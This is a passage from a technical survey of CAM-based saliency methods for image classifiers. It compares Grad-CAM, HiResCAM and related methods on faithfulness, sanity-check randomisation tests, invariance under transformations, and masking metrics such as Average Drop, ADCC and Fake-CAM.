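Grad-CAM located objects slightly better than HiResCAM, as measured by intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the object divided by their combined area. Grad-CAM averaged 29.4% on DenseNet-121 and 31.8% on ResNet-34, compared with 28.9% and 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin reject this measure as a test of explanations. A network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a faithful map would then mark the tracks and overlap little with the train. But they use the measure to judge the network once they have proved that a method is faithful. HiResCAM's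 low overlap suggests that their two networks relied partly on the background or on neighbouring objects.

They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the ResNet-34 maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class. The workers saw the maps side by side, in random order and without the methods' names, and judged which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five people answered each question, which gave 3,750 answers from 42 workers.

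Respondents chose Grad-CAM more often than HiResCAM as the smoother map for all 20 classes, as the more focused map for 18 and as the one with the bigger marked area for 16. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's area bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%. In one of the paper's examples, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the scene that the network had used.

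The workers could not know what the network had used, so their answers don't test faithfulness. They do show a risk in judging maps by eye, since people who prefer the map that best covers the object would often choose the less faithful one. In two examples from chest CT scans, the less faithful map looked worse instead. The network had predicted lung abnormalities, and HiResCAM marked the lungs, but Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network for using the wrong parts of the scan.

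### The masked-network theorem

A direct test of location faithfulness needs a network with places that are known to be unused. Taimeskhanov and colleagues first analysed such a network mathematically. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. All weights that connect the lower half of the pooled feature map to the score are zero. The filter values and the remaining weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, as in a network before training. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell (i,j) satisfies

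E[L_ij] ≥ ((V − 20) / √V) · √(h′w′ / 16π) · (τ² / hw) · ‖m‖

Here h × w is the size of the feature map before pooling, and h′ × w′ is its size after. The patch m contains the pixels under the filter at that cell, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The bound is positive unless the patch is all black, and it is the same for the used and unused halves.

The proof starts from the weight that Grad-CAM gives each channel, which is proportional to the sum of the channel's weights in the linear layer. Half of these are zero and the others are random, so the channel weight is a normal random number with mean zero. For fixed filters, the cell's value before the final ReLU is a sum of such numbers multiplied by activations, so it is also normal with mean zero. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which makes the mean positive and proportional to the standard deviation. Chebyshev's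 inequality then gives a lower bound for this standard deviation, and the number 20 comes from that step.

The positive expectation therefore depends on the ReLU. Before the ReLU, an active cell is as likely to be negative as positive, so a given unused cell is highlighted in about half of all such random networks. A more damaging result is that the exact expectation depends only on the patch beneath the cell, so two cells with the same patch have the same expected value even if one is in the half that the head cannot use.

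Taimeskhanov and colleagues consider the theorem's main limitation to be that it applies only to untrained networks. They cite research in which networks stay close to their initial weights during training under certain conditions, and they also tested a trained network.

### A trained network with a dead zone

This network is a version of VGG-16 without the last max-pooling layer, so its last feature map has 14 × 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues kept all weights from the lower 9 of the 14 rows at zero throughout training. The upper 5 rows have large receptive fields, which together cover the top 170 of the image's 224 pixel rows. The other 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect any score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this strip the dead zone.

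They trained the network on ImageNet, along with an uncut version for comparison. The uncut network's top answer was correct for 71.5% of validation images, and the cut network's for 66.5%. The correct class was among the uncut network's top five answers for 90.4% of images, and among the cut network's for 87.0%. They say the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

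Each test image shows two animals of the same kind, one in the dead zone and one above it, so a method that highlights the animal wherever it appears will fail. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images, with one image per animal class and the same classes in both. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. These composites have a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the dead zone.

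They measured how much of the enlarged map Λ falls in the dead zone:

μ(Λ) = ‖Λ_dead zone‖ / ‖Λ‖

Both norms are square roots of sums of squared map values. A map with the same value everywhere would have μ = √(54/224), or about 0.49. The table gives μ × 100 for the class the network predicted. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations over the images.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
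| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 |

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau published the same theorem and results in short form at the IJCAI conference in 2025, as *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*.

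Every method with one weight per channel put positive values in the dead zone, and the results for the two collections are close. μ is a ratio of square roots, so it can't be read as a percentage of the map. A map with a μ of 0.227, Grad-CAM's average, has about 5% of its sum of squares in the dead zone, compared with 24% for a uniform map. Most methods did much better than a uniform map, but none came near zero.

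XGrad-CAM did no better than Grad-CAM, although Fu and colleagues found a far smaller conservation error for it on VGG-16. This fits the derivation, because a method can correct the map's total without moving any of it to the right place. EigenCAM shows the main pattern in the activations without using the class or the head, so it has no information about which cells the head uses. It put slightly more of its map in the dead zone than a uniform map would. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the highest score when its own map masks the image, but it still cannot separate two cells with the same activations.

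HiResCAM scored zero even though this network has three fully connected layers and so falls outside Draelos and Carin's guarantee. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, but its formula would also give zero. HiResCAM's drawback is that its map is blank over 61% of the image, while only 24% is unseen by the network.

For the other methods, μ is a lenient measure. The head cannot use 9 of the 14 grid rows, but the dead zone covers fewer than four of them. Positive values in the remaining unused rows do not count as errors, because the pixels at those positions can affect the score through cells higher up.

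### Whether ordinary networks have unused places

One objection is that people don't cut off nine rows of a working network in practice. Taimeskhanov and colleagues reply that they only forced many weights to zero and didn't design the network to defeat any particular method, unlike earlier work that trained networks to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps. They also defend the theorem's single linear layer on the grounds that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet pools each channel before its linear layer and the theorem's network doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to ResNet's last layer.

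In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) created unused places without cutting weights during training. Their DiFull test arranges four images in a 2 × 2 grid, passes each one separately through the convolutional layers of a trained network, and gives each its own copy of the classification head, so the score for one image cannot depend on the other three. The top left and bottom right images belong to the same class, and a method's result is the share of its positive values that falls on the correct image. They ran the test on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, using only images the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

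In one example, Grad-CAM marked a butterfly in the bottom right corner of a grid of four images, although it could not have influenced the score. The gradients are zero for three of the four images, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid and applies the average to all four. If the two images of the same class produced identical activations, Grad-CAM would give them identical maps.

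Rao and colleagues accept that DiFull is also artificial, and they offer a more natural version, DiPart, in which the four images go through the network together and are separated only at the heads, which pool over different areas. Some information can then cross the borders between images. For networks with small receptive fields, the two tests gave very similar results.

Unused places are common in tasks other than whole-image classification, such as segmentation, where an output pixel often depends on only a few cells. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) argues that Seg-Grad-CAM inherits Grad-CAM's inaccuracies and proposes Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM, which keeps the gradients of individual cells. Object detectors are similar, because they score each candidate box mainly from the features inside it. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM to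 explain the Faster R-CNN detector on aerial photographs of animals, and chooses them because they don't average over positions. The animals are often small or partly hidden, so a map that spreads beyond them would be little use. Draelos and Carin's full guarantee does not cover such a detector, but a cell that cannot affect a box's score still gets zero.

### Zero gradients in saturated heads

A HiResCAM map can give a cell a value of zero even when the head uses that cell. In the saturated example from earlier, y = min(8A₁, 2), HiResCAM leaves the first cell blank, but removing that cell would lower the score from 2 to 0. The map is location-faithful because it marks no unused cell, but it misses the only cell that affects the score.

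With a non-linear head, a non-zero value shows that the cell can affect the score, but a zero may mean that the cell has no influence, that the head is saturated or that the cell's activations are zero. Saturation cannot occur with one fully connected layer. Nor can saturation explain the results for the masked network, because its weights from the lower rows are zero for every image.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues argue that gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features in an image. This criticism applies to Grad-CAM as much as to HiResCAM. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes SSG-CAM, which tries to reduce gradient noise and saturation by smoothing the gradients with a Gaussian kernel and adding a second-order term. If the kernel extends over neighbouring grid cells, it will spread weight from cells the model used into neighbouring cells it didn't use, and the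 map will no longer be location-faithful.

Hamilton and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the feature map, which can handle saturation without losing location faithfulness. A cell that cannot affect the score has a zero gradient at every point on the integration path, so its integral is zero.

However, integrated gradients can give credit to a cell that made no difference to the image's score. Suppose a head computes y = max(A₁, 3A₂ − 4) and the activations are (2, 3). The score of 5 comes entirely from the second cell, so removing the first leaves it unchanged. But along the path from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the first cell determines the score for the first four sevenths of the way, so integrated gradients give it about 1.14 and the second cell 3.86. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the first cell can affect the score when the second is weak. HiResCAM leaves the first cell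 blank but gives the second 9, almost twice the score.

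## Whether the map responds to changes in the model and the input

Location faithfulness is a property of one map for one network. We can also alter the network or the image and see how the map changes. It seems reasonable to require that the map change when we destroy what the network learned, stay the same when we rewrite the network without changing its computation, and, when we move the image, move with it.

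### Destroying what the network learned

An edge detector, which draws the outlines in a photograph, can produce output that looks much like a saliency map without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that would detect a saliency method whose output likewise doesn't depend on the classifier.

The parameter randomisation test starts with a trained network and its map for some image. The tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map for the same image, then does the same with the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. A second version of the test randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

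The label randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorise these labels, because they are unrelated to the images. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared maps of the same test images from a network trained on the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels.

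They concluded that Grad-CAM passes these tests and Guided Grad-CAM fails. Grad-CAM's maps changed as the weights became random, and they broke up into disconnected patches when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Guided backpropagation barely responded to random weights. For a skeletal X-ray, its maps for a trained network and a completely random one were almost impossible to tell apart. The product therefore keeps its sharp outlines whatever the network has learned.

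### How to compare two maps

The verdict on Grad-CAM depends on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, a comparison of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two images. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the original as those of the two failing methods. For windows A and B, the index is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

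where μ is the mean of a window, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are blank in a window, the index is 1. If the windows are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second factor becomes C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With the usual C₂ of 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, this is about 0.005 for two windows of uniform random noise. For two smooth windows with variances of 0.0001, it is 0.82. An enlarged CAM map is smooth and often blank over large areas, which probably explains much of its high SSIM.

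*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that, among maps with given local means and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for pure noise. A method can therefore improve its result on the randomization test by adding noise to its maps. Gradient maps are already noisy, and they do very well on this test.

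Whether a method passes the test can also depend on the signs of the map's values. Binder and colleagues cite work by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients fail the test with absolute values but pass it with signed values. A rectified Grad-CAM map has no negative values, so this choice makes no difference to it.

### What a half-random network keeps

Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. When only the head is random, the feature map is unchanged, and a CAM map is a new combination of the same channels. In the four-cell example, the activations are (4, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 2). Suppose we replace the two weights with independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The expected value of a cell after rectification is τ/√(2π) times the square root of the sum of its squared activations, which gives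 1.60τ, 0.40τ, 0.89τ and 0.80τ. The rectified trained map was 8, 0, 3 and 0. The top left cell has the highest value in both, so the two maps should remain somewhat similar even if the method follows the head exactly.

Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for a single unit with random weights. They compare two groups with the same number of activations, a strong group and a weak group, where the strong group's values are at least five times as large. If the strong group's total contribution to the unit is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most about 6%.

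Shortcut connections preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, because most of the signal went around the random layer. Their maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, hardly changed, which was right because the network's behaviour had hardly changed either.

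They also found that guided backpropagation and several relevance propagation methods, which do poorly when the network is randomised, clearly beat gradient maps in tests that blur the highlighted regions. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Grad-CAM's results support this caution, since it passed the test of Adebayo and colleagues but highlighted the dead zone of the masked network.

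Researchers still use the test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies it to a method that explains the similarity a network computes between two inputs. When the layers were randomised from the top down to the fourth of four listed layers, the new map's rank correlation with the original was 0.02. When only that fourth layer was randomised, the correlation was 0.92. This high correlation could mean that the map is insensitive to the layer, or that the layer has little effect on the output. Telling which would require measuring how much the output changed.

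*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps made before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. This conclusion is too strong, because maps of pure noise would also have low similarity.

### Whether the choice of pictures decides the result

A map can also stay the same because the trained and the random network both respond to the only object in the picture. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, there is nothing else to mark. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the test. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses, so they average the difference between maps over several tasks t:

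Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, M_t the network trained on task t, M′ a random network, and P(t | x) the probability of the task given the image.

They then built tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would mark. In one, each image joins two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group of classes determines the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but both halves for a random network and for one that had not been trained on the pairs. Plain gradients did the same.

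This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But it does not make the method much more useful on ordinary photographs with one central object, where its map still looks the same for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld showed example maps for two gradient methods and did not test Grad-CAM. Their argument also applies to Grad-CAM, because how much its map changes depends partly on whether the picture contains anything else to highlight.

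### Changes that leave the computation the same

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the opposite requirement. They add a constant m to the input and correct the bias of the first layer so that nothing else changes. For a unit with weights w and bias b₁, the new bias is

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

and the unit's value is then w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁, exactly as before. For example, a pixel of 0.5 with a weight of 2 and a bias of 1 gives 2. If we shift the pixel by −1, it becomes −0.5, the bias becomes 3, and the result is still 2.

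Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 1 for the first version and −1 for the second, although the two networks do the same thing. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits, with one network for pixel values from 0 to 1 and another for values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation each gave the same maps for both networks. Gradient times input gave different maps, and integrated gradients gave the same maps only with a suitable baseline. When the shift had the shape of a hand-drawn cat, several methods produced maps for a digit that visibly contained the cat.

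The tests did not include CAM methods, but the result for most of them follows from the derivation. If the first layer's output is the same in both networks, so are all later feature maps and the gradients with respect to them. CAM, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, XGrad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ use nothing else, so they produce identical maps for the two networks. The same is true of Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM, which use only the feature maps and the layers after them.

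The derivation holds at the edges of the image only if the border that convolutional networks usually add, which is made of zeros, shifts along with the pixels. For example, if a 3 × 3 filter has weights that are all 1 and the pixels shift by −1, the bias rises by 9 to compensate. In a corner, the filter covers only four image pixels, so the shift lowers its sum by only 4 and the result is 5 too high. A border of −1 instead of 0 corrects this.

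Score-CAM may fail this test because it multiplies the input image by a mask. Multiplying a pixel by zero makes it black on the scale from 0 to 1 but white on the scale from −1 to 0, so the two networks receive different masked images and can produce different channel weights. This result is also derived rather than measured. Blending the image with a fixed background colour, and shifting that colour along with the image, would avoid the problem. Integrated Grad-CAM has a similar weakness if its starting image is always zero, because zero no longer represents black after the shift.

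Another harmless change is the rescaling from the discussion of the driving networks, which doubles one channel of the feature map and halves its weights in the head. If we do this to the second channel of the four-cell example, CAM, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give the same map. The original Ablation-CAM gives a different map because its channel weights stay at 1.5 and −0.5 while the second channel's activations double. Its map goes from 6, −0.5, 2.5 and −1 to 6, −1, 2 and −2. The LIFT-CAM and Score-CAM maps change for the same reason.

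Sundararajan, Taly and Yan propose a stricter requirement called implementation invariance, under which any two networks with identical outputs must have identical maps, however they compute those outputs. No CAM method can guarantee this. Suppose we add to a ResNet-50 a layer that moves every channel of the last feature map one cell to the left. Pooling does not depend on position, so all scores stay the same if the column that drops off the edge contains only zeros. But the map from the new last layer is shifted 32 pixels to the left.

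### Moving and recolouring the image

A saliency map should follow a dog that moves across the picture, and it should ignore a slight change in brightness. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, turned these expectations into two measures. Consistency is the average SSIM between the maps before and after a transformation that leaves the predicted class the same. If the transformation moves the image, they first move the second map back. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases in which the prediction changes, either because of a transformation or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

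COSE = 2 · sensitivity · consistency / (sensitivity + consistency)

A map that never changes has perfect consistency but a COSE of zero.

Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, they used networks saved during ordinary training instead of random weights, because they doubt anyone can predict how a map should respond when a network is artificially damaged. They tested seven saliency methods on five image collections, using two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The transformations included shifts, rotations, flips, blur and changes of contrast, all of which the networks had seen in training. The table gives COSE in per cent for ResNet-50, with the average over all networks and collections in the last column. BlurIG is a version of integrated gradients whose path runs through blurred images.

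| Method | Caltech101 (objects) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CUB200 (birds) | EuroSAT (satellite) | Oxford102 (flowers) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 61.86 | 62.29 | 44.01 | 62.27 | 61.90 | 64.66 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.41 | 42.75 | 40.74 | 45.17 | 40.30 | 54.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.80 | 51.20 | 60.05 | 46.14 | 55.07 | 61.33 |
| BlurIG | 65.77 | 60.47 | 58.63 | 57.28 | 61.13 | 63.23 |

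Grad-CAM had the best overall COSE and the highest average consistency. Its maps also grew more similar to the final map as the network's accuracy improved. Grad-CAM++ came second in consistency but last in COSE, so its sensitivity must be low. This fits its formula, which gives all strongly positive channels similar totals and so shrinks the differences between classes.

On the bird photographs, Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 did much worse than integrated gradients. Daroya and colleagues attribute this to the large areas that CAM methods mark. If the map covers most of the bird for every species, it can't change much when the prediction changes.

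Because COSE relies on SSIM, its consistency score unduly favours smooth maps and its sensitivity score unduly favours noisy ones. COSE also treats a change of prediction as a sign that the evidence has changed. But if a model scores a photograph of a dog almost equally for two similar breeds, a tiny change in the scores can switch the predicted class, even though the maps before and after the switch may both correctly highlight the dog's face.

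Even a very small shift of the image can change a model's computation without changing its prediction. Pooling divides the image into fixed blocks, and a shift moves values from one block to another. For example, if a layer keeps the larger value of each pair in a row of eight, shifting the row by one position changes which values are paired.

| Shift | Values before pooling | Grid after pooling | Sum |
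|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 0 6 4 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |
| one pixel | 0 0 0 6 4 0 0 0 | 0 6 4 0 | 10 |
| two pixels | 0 0 0 0 6 4 0 0 | 0 0 6 0 | 6 |

Shifting the input by two pixels, the width of one grid cell, moves the grid map by exactly one cell, but shifting it by one pixel changes the map's shape. If the head adds up the cells, the one-pixel shift also raises the score from 6 to 10, so a map that conserves the score must change too. Cells are 16 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 32 in ResNet-50, so most small shifts are not a whole number of cells. The network itself can therefore cause a lower consistency score, and a faithful map should reflect the network's change. Daroya and colleagues found that larger geometric transformations made little difference to the scores, but they did not examine shifts smaller than a cell separately.

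### Reliability axioms from 2026

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) focus on stability. They measure an explanation's average drift, Δ, under a small change and convert it into a reliability score of 1/(1 + Δ). Their four axioms require an explanation to withstand input noise, duplicated features, small model updates and small shifts in the data. They say that gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++ are only partly stable under noise and violate the axioms on duplicated features and data shifts.

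In Sengupta and colleagues' image comparison, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.87 for noise and 0.77 for model updates, compared with 0.94 and 0.89 for integrated gradients. They gave no scores for Grad-CAM++ on the two axioms it supposedly breaks. An explanation that never changed would score a perfect 1, and they accept that reliability is necessary but not sufficient.

The axioms were written for lists of features, such as the temperature and past demand in a forecast of electricity use, but the noise axiom also applies to heat maps. As printed, it assumes that the explanation changes at a limited rate and derives a bound from this, so the bound is guaranteed only for maps that meet the assumption. With the linear head of ResNet-50, the raw maps of both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ change continuously with the image. With a head that computes ReLU(A − 1), the gradient-times-activation map jumps from 0 to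 about 1 as A passes 1. Min–max normalisation can cause a jump on any network, because it rescales a nearly flat map with values of 0.001 and 0 to values of 1 and 0.

The axiom on duplicated features does not suit images. It requires that if two features become identical, merging them does not change the explanation of the one that remains. This makes sense for a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. But two neighbouring pixels with the same colour are still in different places, and the map for a photograph of two identical dogs should mark both.

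The axiom also conflicts with conservation. Suppose the score is the sum of two features, each equal to 3, and a map gives 3 to each. Merging them produces one feature equal to 6. Conservation requires the map to give this feature 6, so that the map adds up to the score, but the axiom requires it to keep its 3. Duplicated channels are a better counterpart in a CAM map. If we copy a channel and split its weight in the head between the two copies, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map as before, since they add up the channels within each cell. Score-CAM gives a different map, because its softmax gives the copy its own weight.

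The axiom on model updates requires the reliability score to approach 1 as the drift approaches zero, so it concerns the score and not the explanation. The measurement behind it compares maps from successive stages of training and works unchanged for heat maps.

For shifts in the data, Sengupta and colleagues compare the average explanation over two collections. An average is meaningful for a column of temperatures because the column measures the same thing in every row. Pixel (50, 80) may show a dog in one photograph and the sky in the next, so the average of many maps mostly reflects where photographers place their subjects. The comparison would make more sense for images with a fixed layout, such as chest X-rays. Sengupta and colleagues leave the CIFAR-10 photographs out of their main table because they consider drift in image maps not directly comparable with drift in tables and time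 series.

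## What masking tests measure

Most papers that propose a CAM method evaluate it with masking tests, which hide part of an image according to its map and record how the model's confidence changes. Hiding the parts that the model used should lower its confidence, while hiding the rest should make little difference. These papers don't measure whether a map's values add up to the score or whether the map stays blank in regions that cannot affect the score.

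### Four scores

Average Drop and Increase in Confidence, also called Average Increase, multiply the image by its own map. After enlargement and min–max normalisation, a pixel with the map value 1 keeps its brightness and a pixel with the value 0 turns black. If P(x) is the model's probability for the class and M is the normalised map, the two scores for N images are

Average Drop = (100/N) Σ max(0, P(x) − P(x·M)) / P(x)

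Increase in Confidence = (100/N) · (number of images with P(x·M) > P(x))

A good map should have a low Average Drop and a high Increase in Confidence.

Deletion starts with the full image and removes pixels in order, from the highest map value to the lowest. Insertion starts with a black or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. Both record P after every step, and the score is the area under the curve of P. A good map should make P fall early in deletion, giving a low score, and rise early in insertion, giving a high score.

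For example, suppose an image has four patches that contribute 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 to the class score. A black patch contributes nothing, a patch at half brightness contributes half, and the only other class scores 0. The original image scores 0.8, which gives a probability of 69.0%. The rectified and normalised map is 1, 0, 0.375 and 0, so the masked image scores 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.9125, which gives 71.4%. The confidence rises because the mask removes the two patches that lowered the class score.

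In a second image, the patches contribute 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 2.4, the probability is 91.7% and the normalised map is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Masking lowers the score to 1.4 and the probability to 80.2%, a relative drop of 12.5%. Over both images, Average Drop is 6.3% and Increase in Confidence is 50%.

The next table shows deletion and insertion for the first image, using the order of the raw map.

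| Patches removed or added | P during deletion | P during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Area under the curve | 0.49 | 0.69 |

### Scale and width

Multiplying a map by ten changes none of these scores. Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixel values, so they stay the same under any change that keeps this order, such as replacing 8, 3, −1 and −2 by 100, 99, 2 and 1. The other two scores normalise the map before using it to mask the image, which cancels the factor of ten. The four scores therefore cannot show whether a map's values add up to the class score.

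Average Drop penalises even maps with correct proportions. Both maps in the example start from the exact contributions, but confidence for the second image falls by 12.5% because the two middle patches appear at half brightness. Changing its map to 1, 1, 1 and 0 reduces the drop to 3.9%, although this map wrongly presents three unequal contributions as equal. A map with the value 1 everywhere would have no drop because it would leave the image unchanged. Wider maps keep more of the image, so they tend to have smaller drops.

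Average Drop also does not penalize a saliency map for highlighting parts of the image that the network cannot use, because those parts have no influence on the score. Insertion and deletion do penalize this, because ranking such pixels highly delays the steps that change the confidence.

### Fake-CAM and ADCC

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the weakness of Average Drop with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top left corner, whatever the image, class or network. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM's Average Drop was 0.15% for VGG-16 and 0.38% for ResNet-50. The best real method, Score-CAM, had 26.13% and 8.61%.

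Fake-CAM also had the highest Average Increase on four of the six networks, with values between 42% and 48% on all six. Darkening one corner raises or lowers the confidence very slightly, and Average Increase counts every rise equally, however small. Deletion did distinguish Fake-CAM from the real methods. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 32.87%, while the real methods scored between 8.82% and 11.59% (lower is better). Insertion was less reliable, since Fake-CAM's 35.70% beat Grad-CAM's 19.56%.

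As a replacement, Poppi and colleagues proposed a single measure, ADCC, which combines three quantities. Coherency compares the map of the original image with the map of the masked image, using their correlation rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Complexity is the sum of the map's absolute values, which they report as a percentage, with 100% for a map of ones. The third quantity is Average Drop. With all three as fractions, ADCC is a harmonic mean:

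ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

A harmonic mean is low whenever one of its terms is low, so Fake-CAM's complexity of 100% brings its ADCC to almost zero. The table gives results in per cent for two of the six networks. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages Grad-CAM++ over noisy copies of the image. ResNeXt-50 is a later variant of ResNet-50.

| Method | VGG-16: drop | Complexity | ADCC | ResNeXt-50: drop | Complexity | ADCC |
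|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 100.00 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 20.27 | 81.66 | 7.20 | 46.86 | 75.38 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 26.33 | 75.65 | 11.12 | 48.66 | 73.16 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 36.72 | 28.09 | 71.72 | 12.70 | 47.48 | 73.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 15.65 | 53.52 | 28.06 | 25.57 | 76.09 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 13.68 | 46.29 | – | – | – |

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, ADCC ranks the real methods in the same order as Average Drop. On ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101, Grad-CAM moves from last on Average Drop to first on ADCC because its maps are about half as wide as those of the other methods. On ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, Score-CAM stays first, and the other three methods are within one point of each other.

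The VGG-16 results also show that masking scores have little to do with conservation. Fu and colleagues found that XGrad-CAM had the smallest conservation error on this network, followed by Grad-CAM and then Grad-CAM++. Average Drop and ADCC both rank the three methods in the opposite order.

ADCC closes one loophole, but a method that marks the same spot in the centre of every photograph could still score well. Its coherency would be 100%, since its map never changes. With a complexity of 20% and an Average Drop of 40%, which is plausible for photographs with a central subject, its ADCC would be 76.6%, higher than Grad-CAM's 75.3% on ResNet-50. ADCC also penalises wide maps, even when a wide map is needed because the network uses the whole scene.

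### Images unlike the training data

When a model's confidence falls after masking, the mask may have removed evidence, or the black region itself may have lowered the confidence because such regions are rare in training photographs. The test cannot separate these two causes. The replacement colour also matters, because painting a black cat's pixels black removes very little. If the software applies the mask after subtracting the average colour from the image, a standard preparation step, the masked pixels turn grey instead of black.

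*Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) replaces each removed patch with the same patch from a heavily blurred copy of the image, and states that this adds no artefacts. The method avoids the hard edges of blacked-out patches, but a photograph that is sharp in some places and blurred in others is also unusual. The blurred patches keep their colours too, which may be enough to recognise a lawn or a fire engine. Retraining the network on masked images would make such images familiar, but the test would then describe the retrained network, not the original one.

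Comparing methods on the same images only partly corrects for the unnatural look of masked images. A wide, smooth mask produces a more natural picture than a mask with many small holes, so a method can score better because of the shape of its maps as well as their accuracy.

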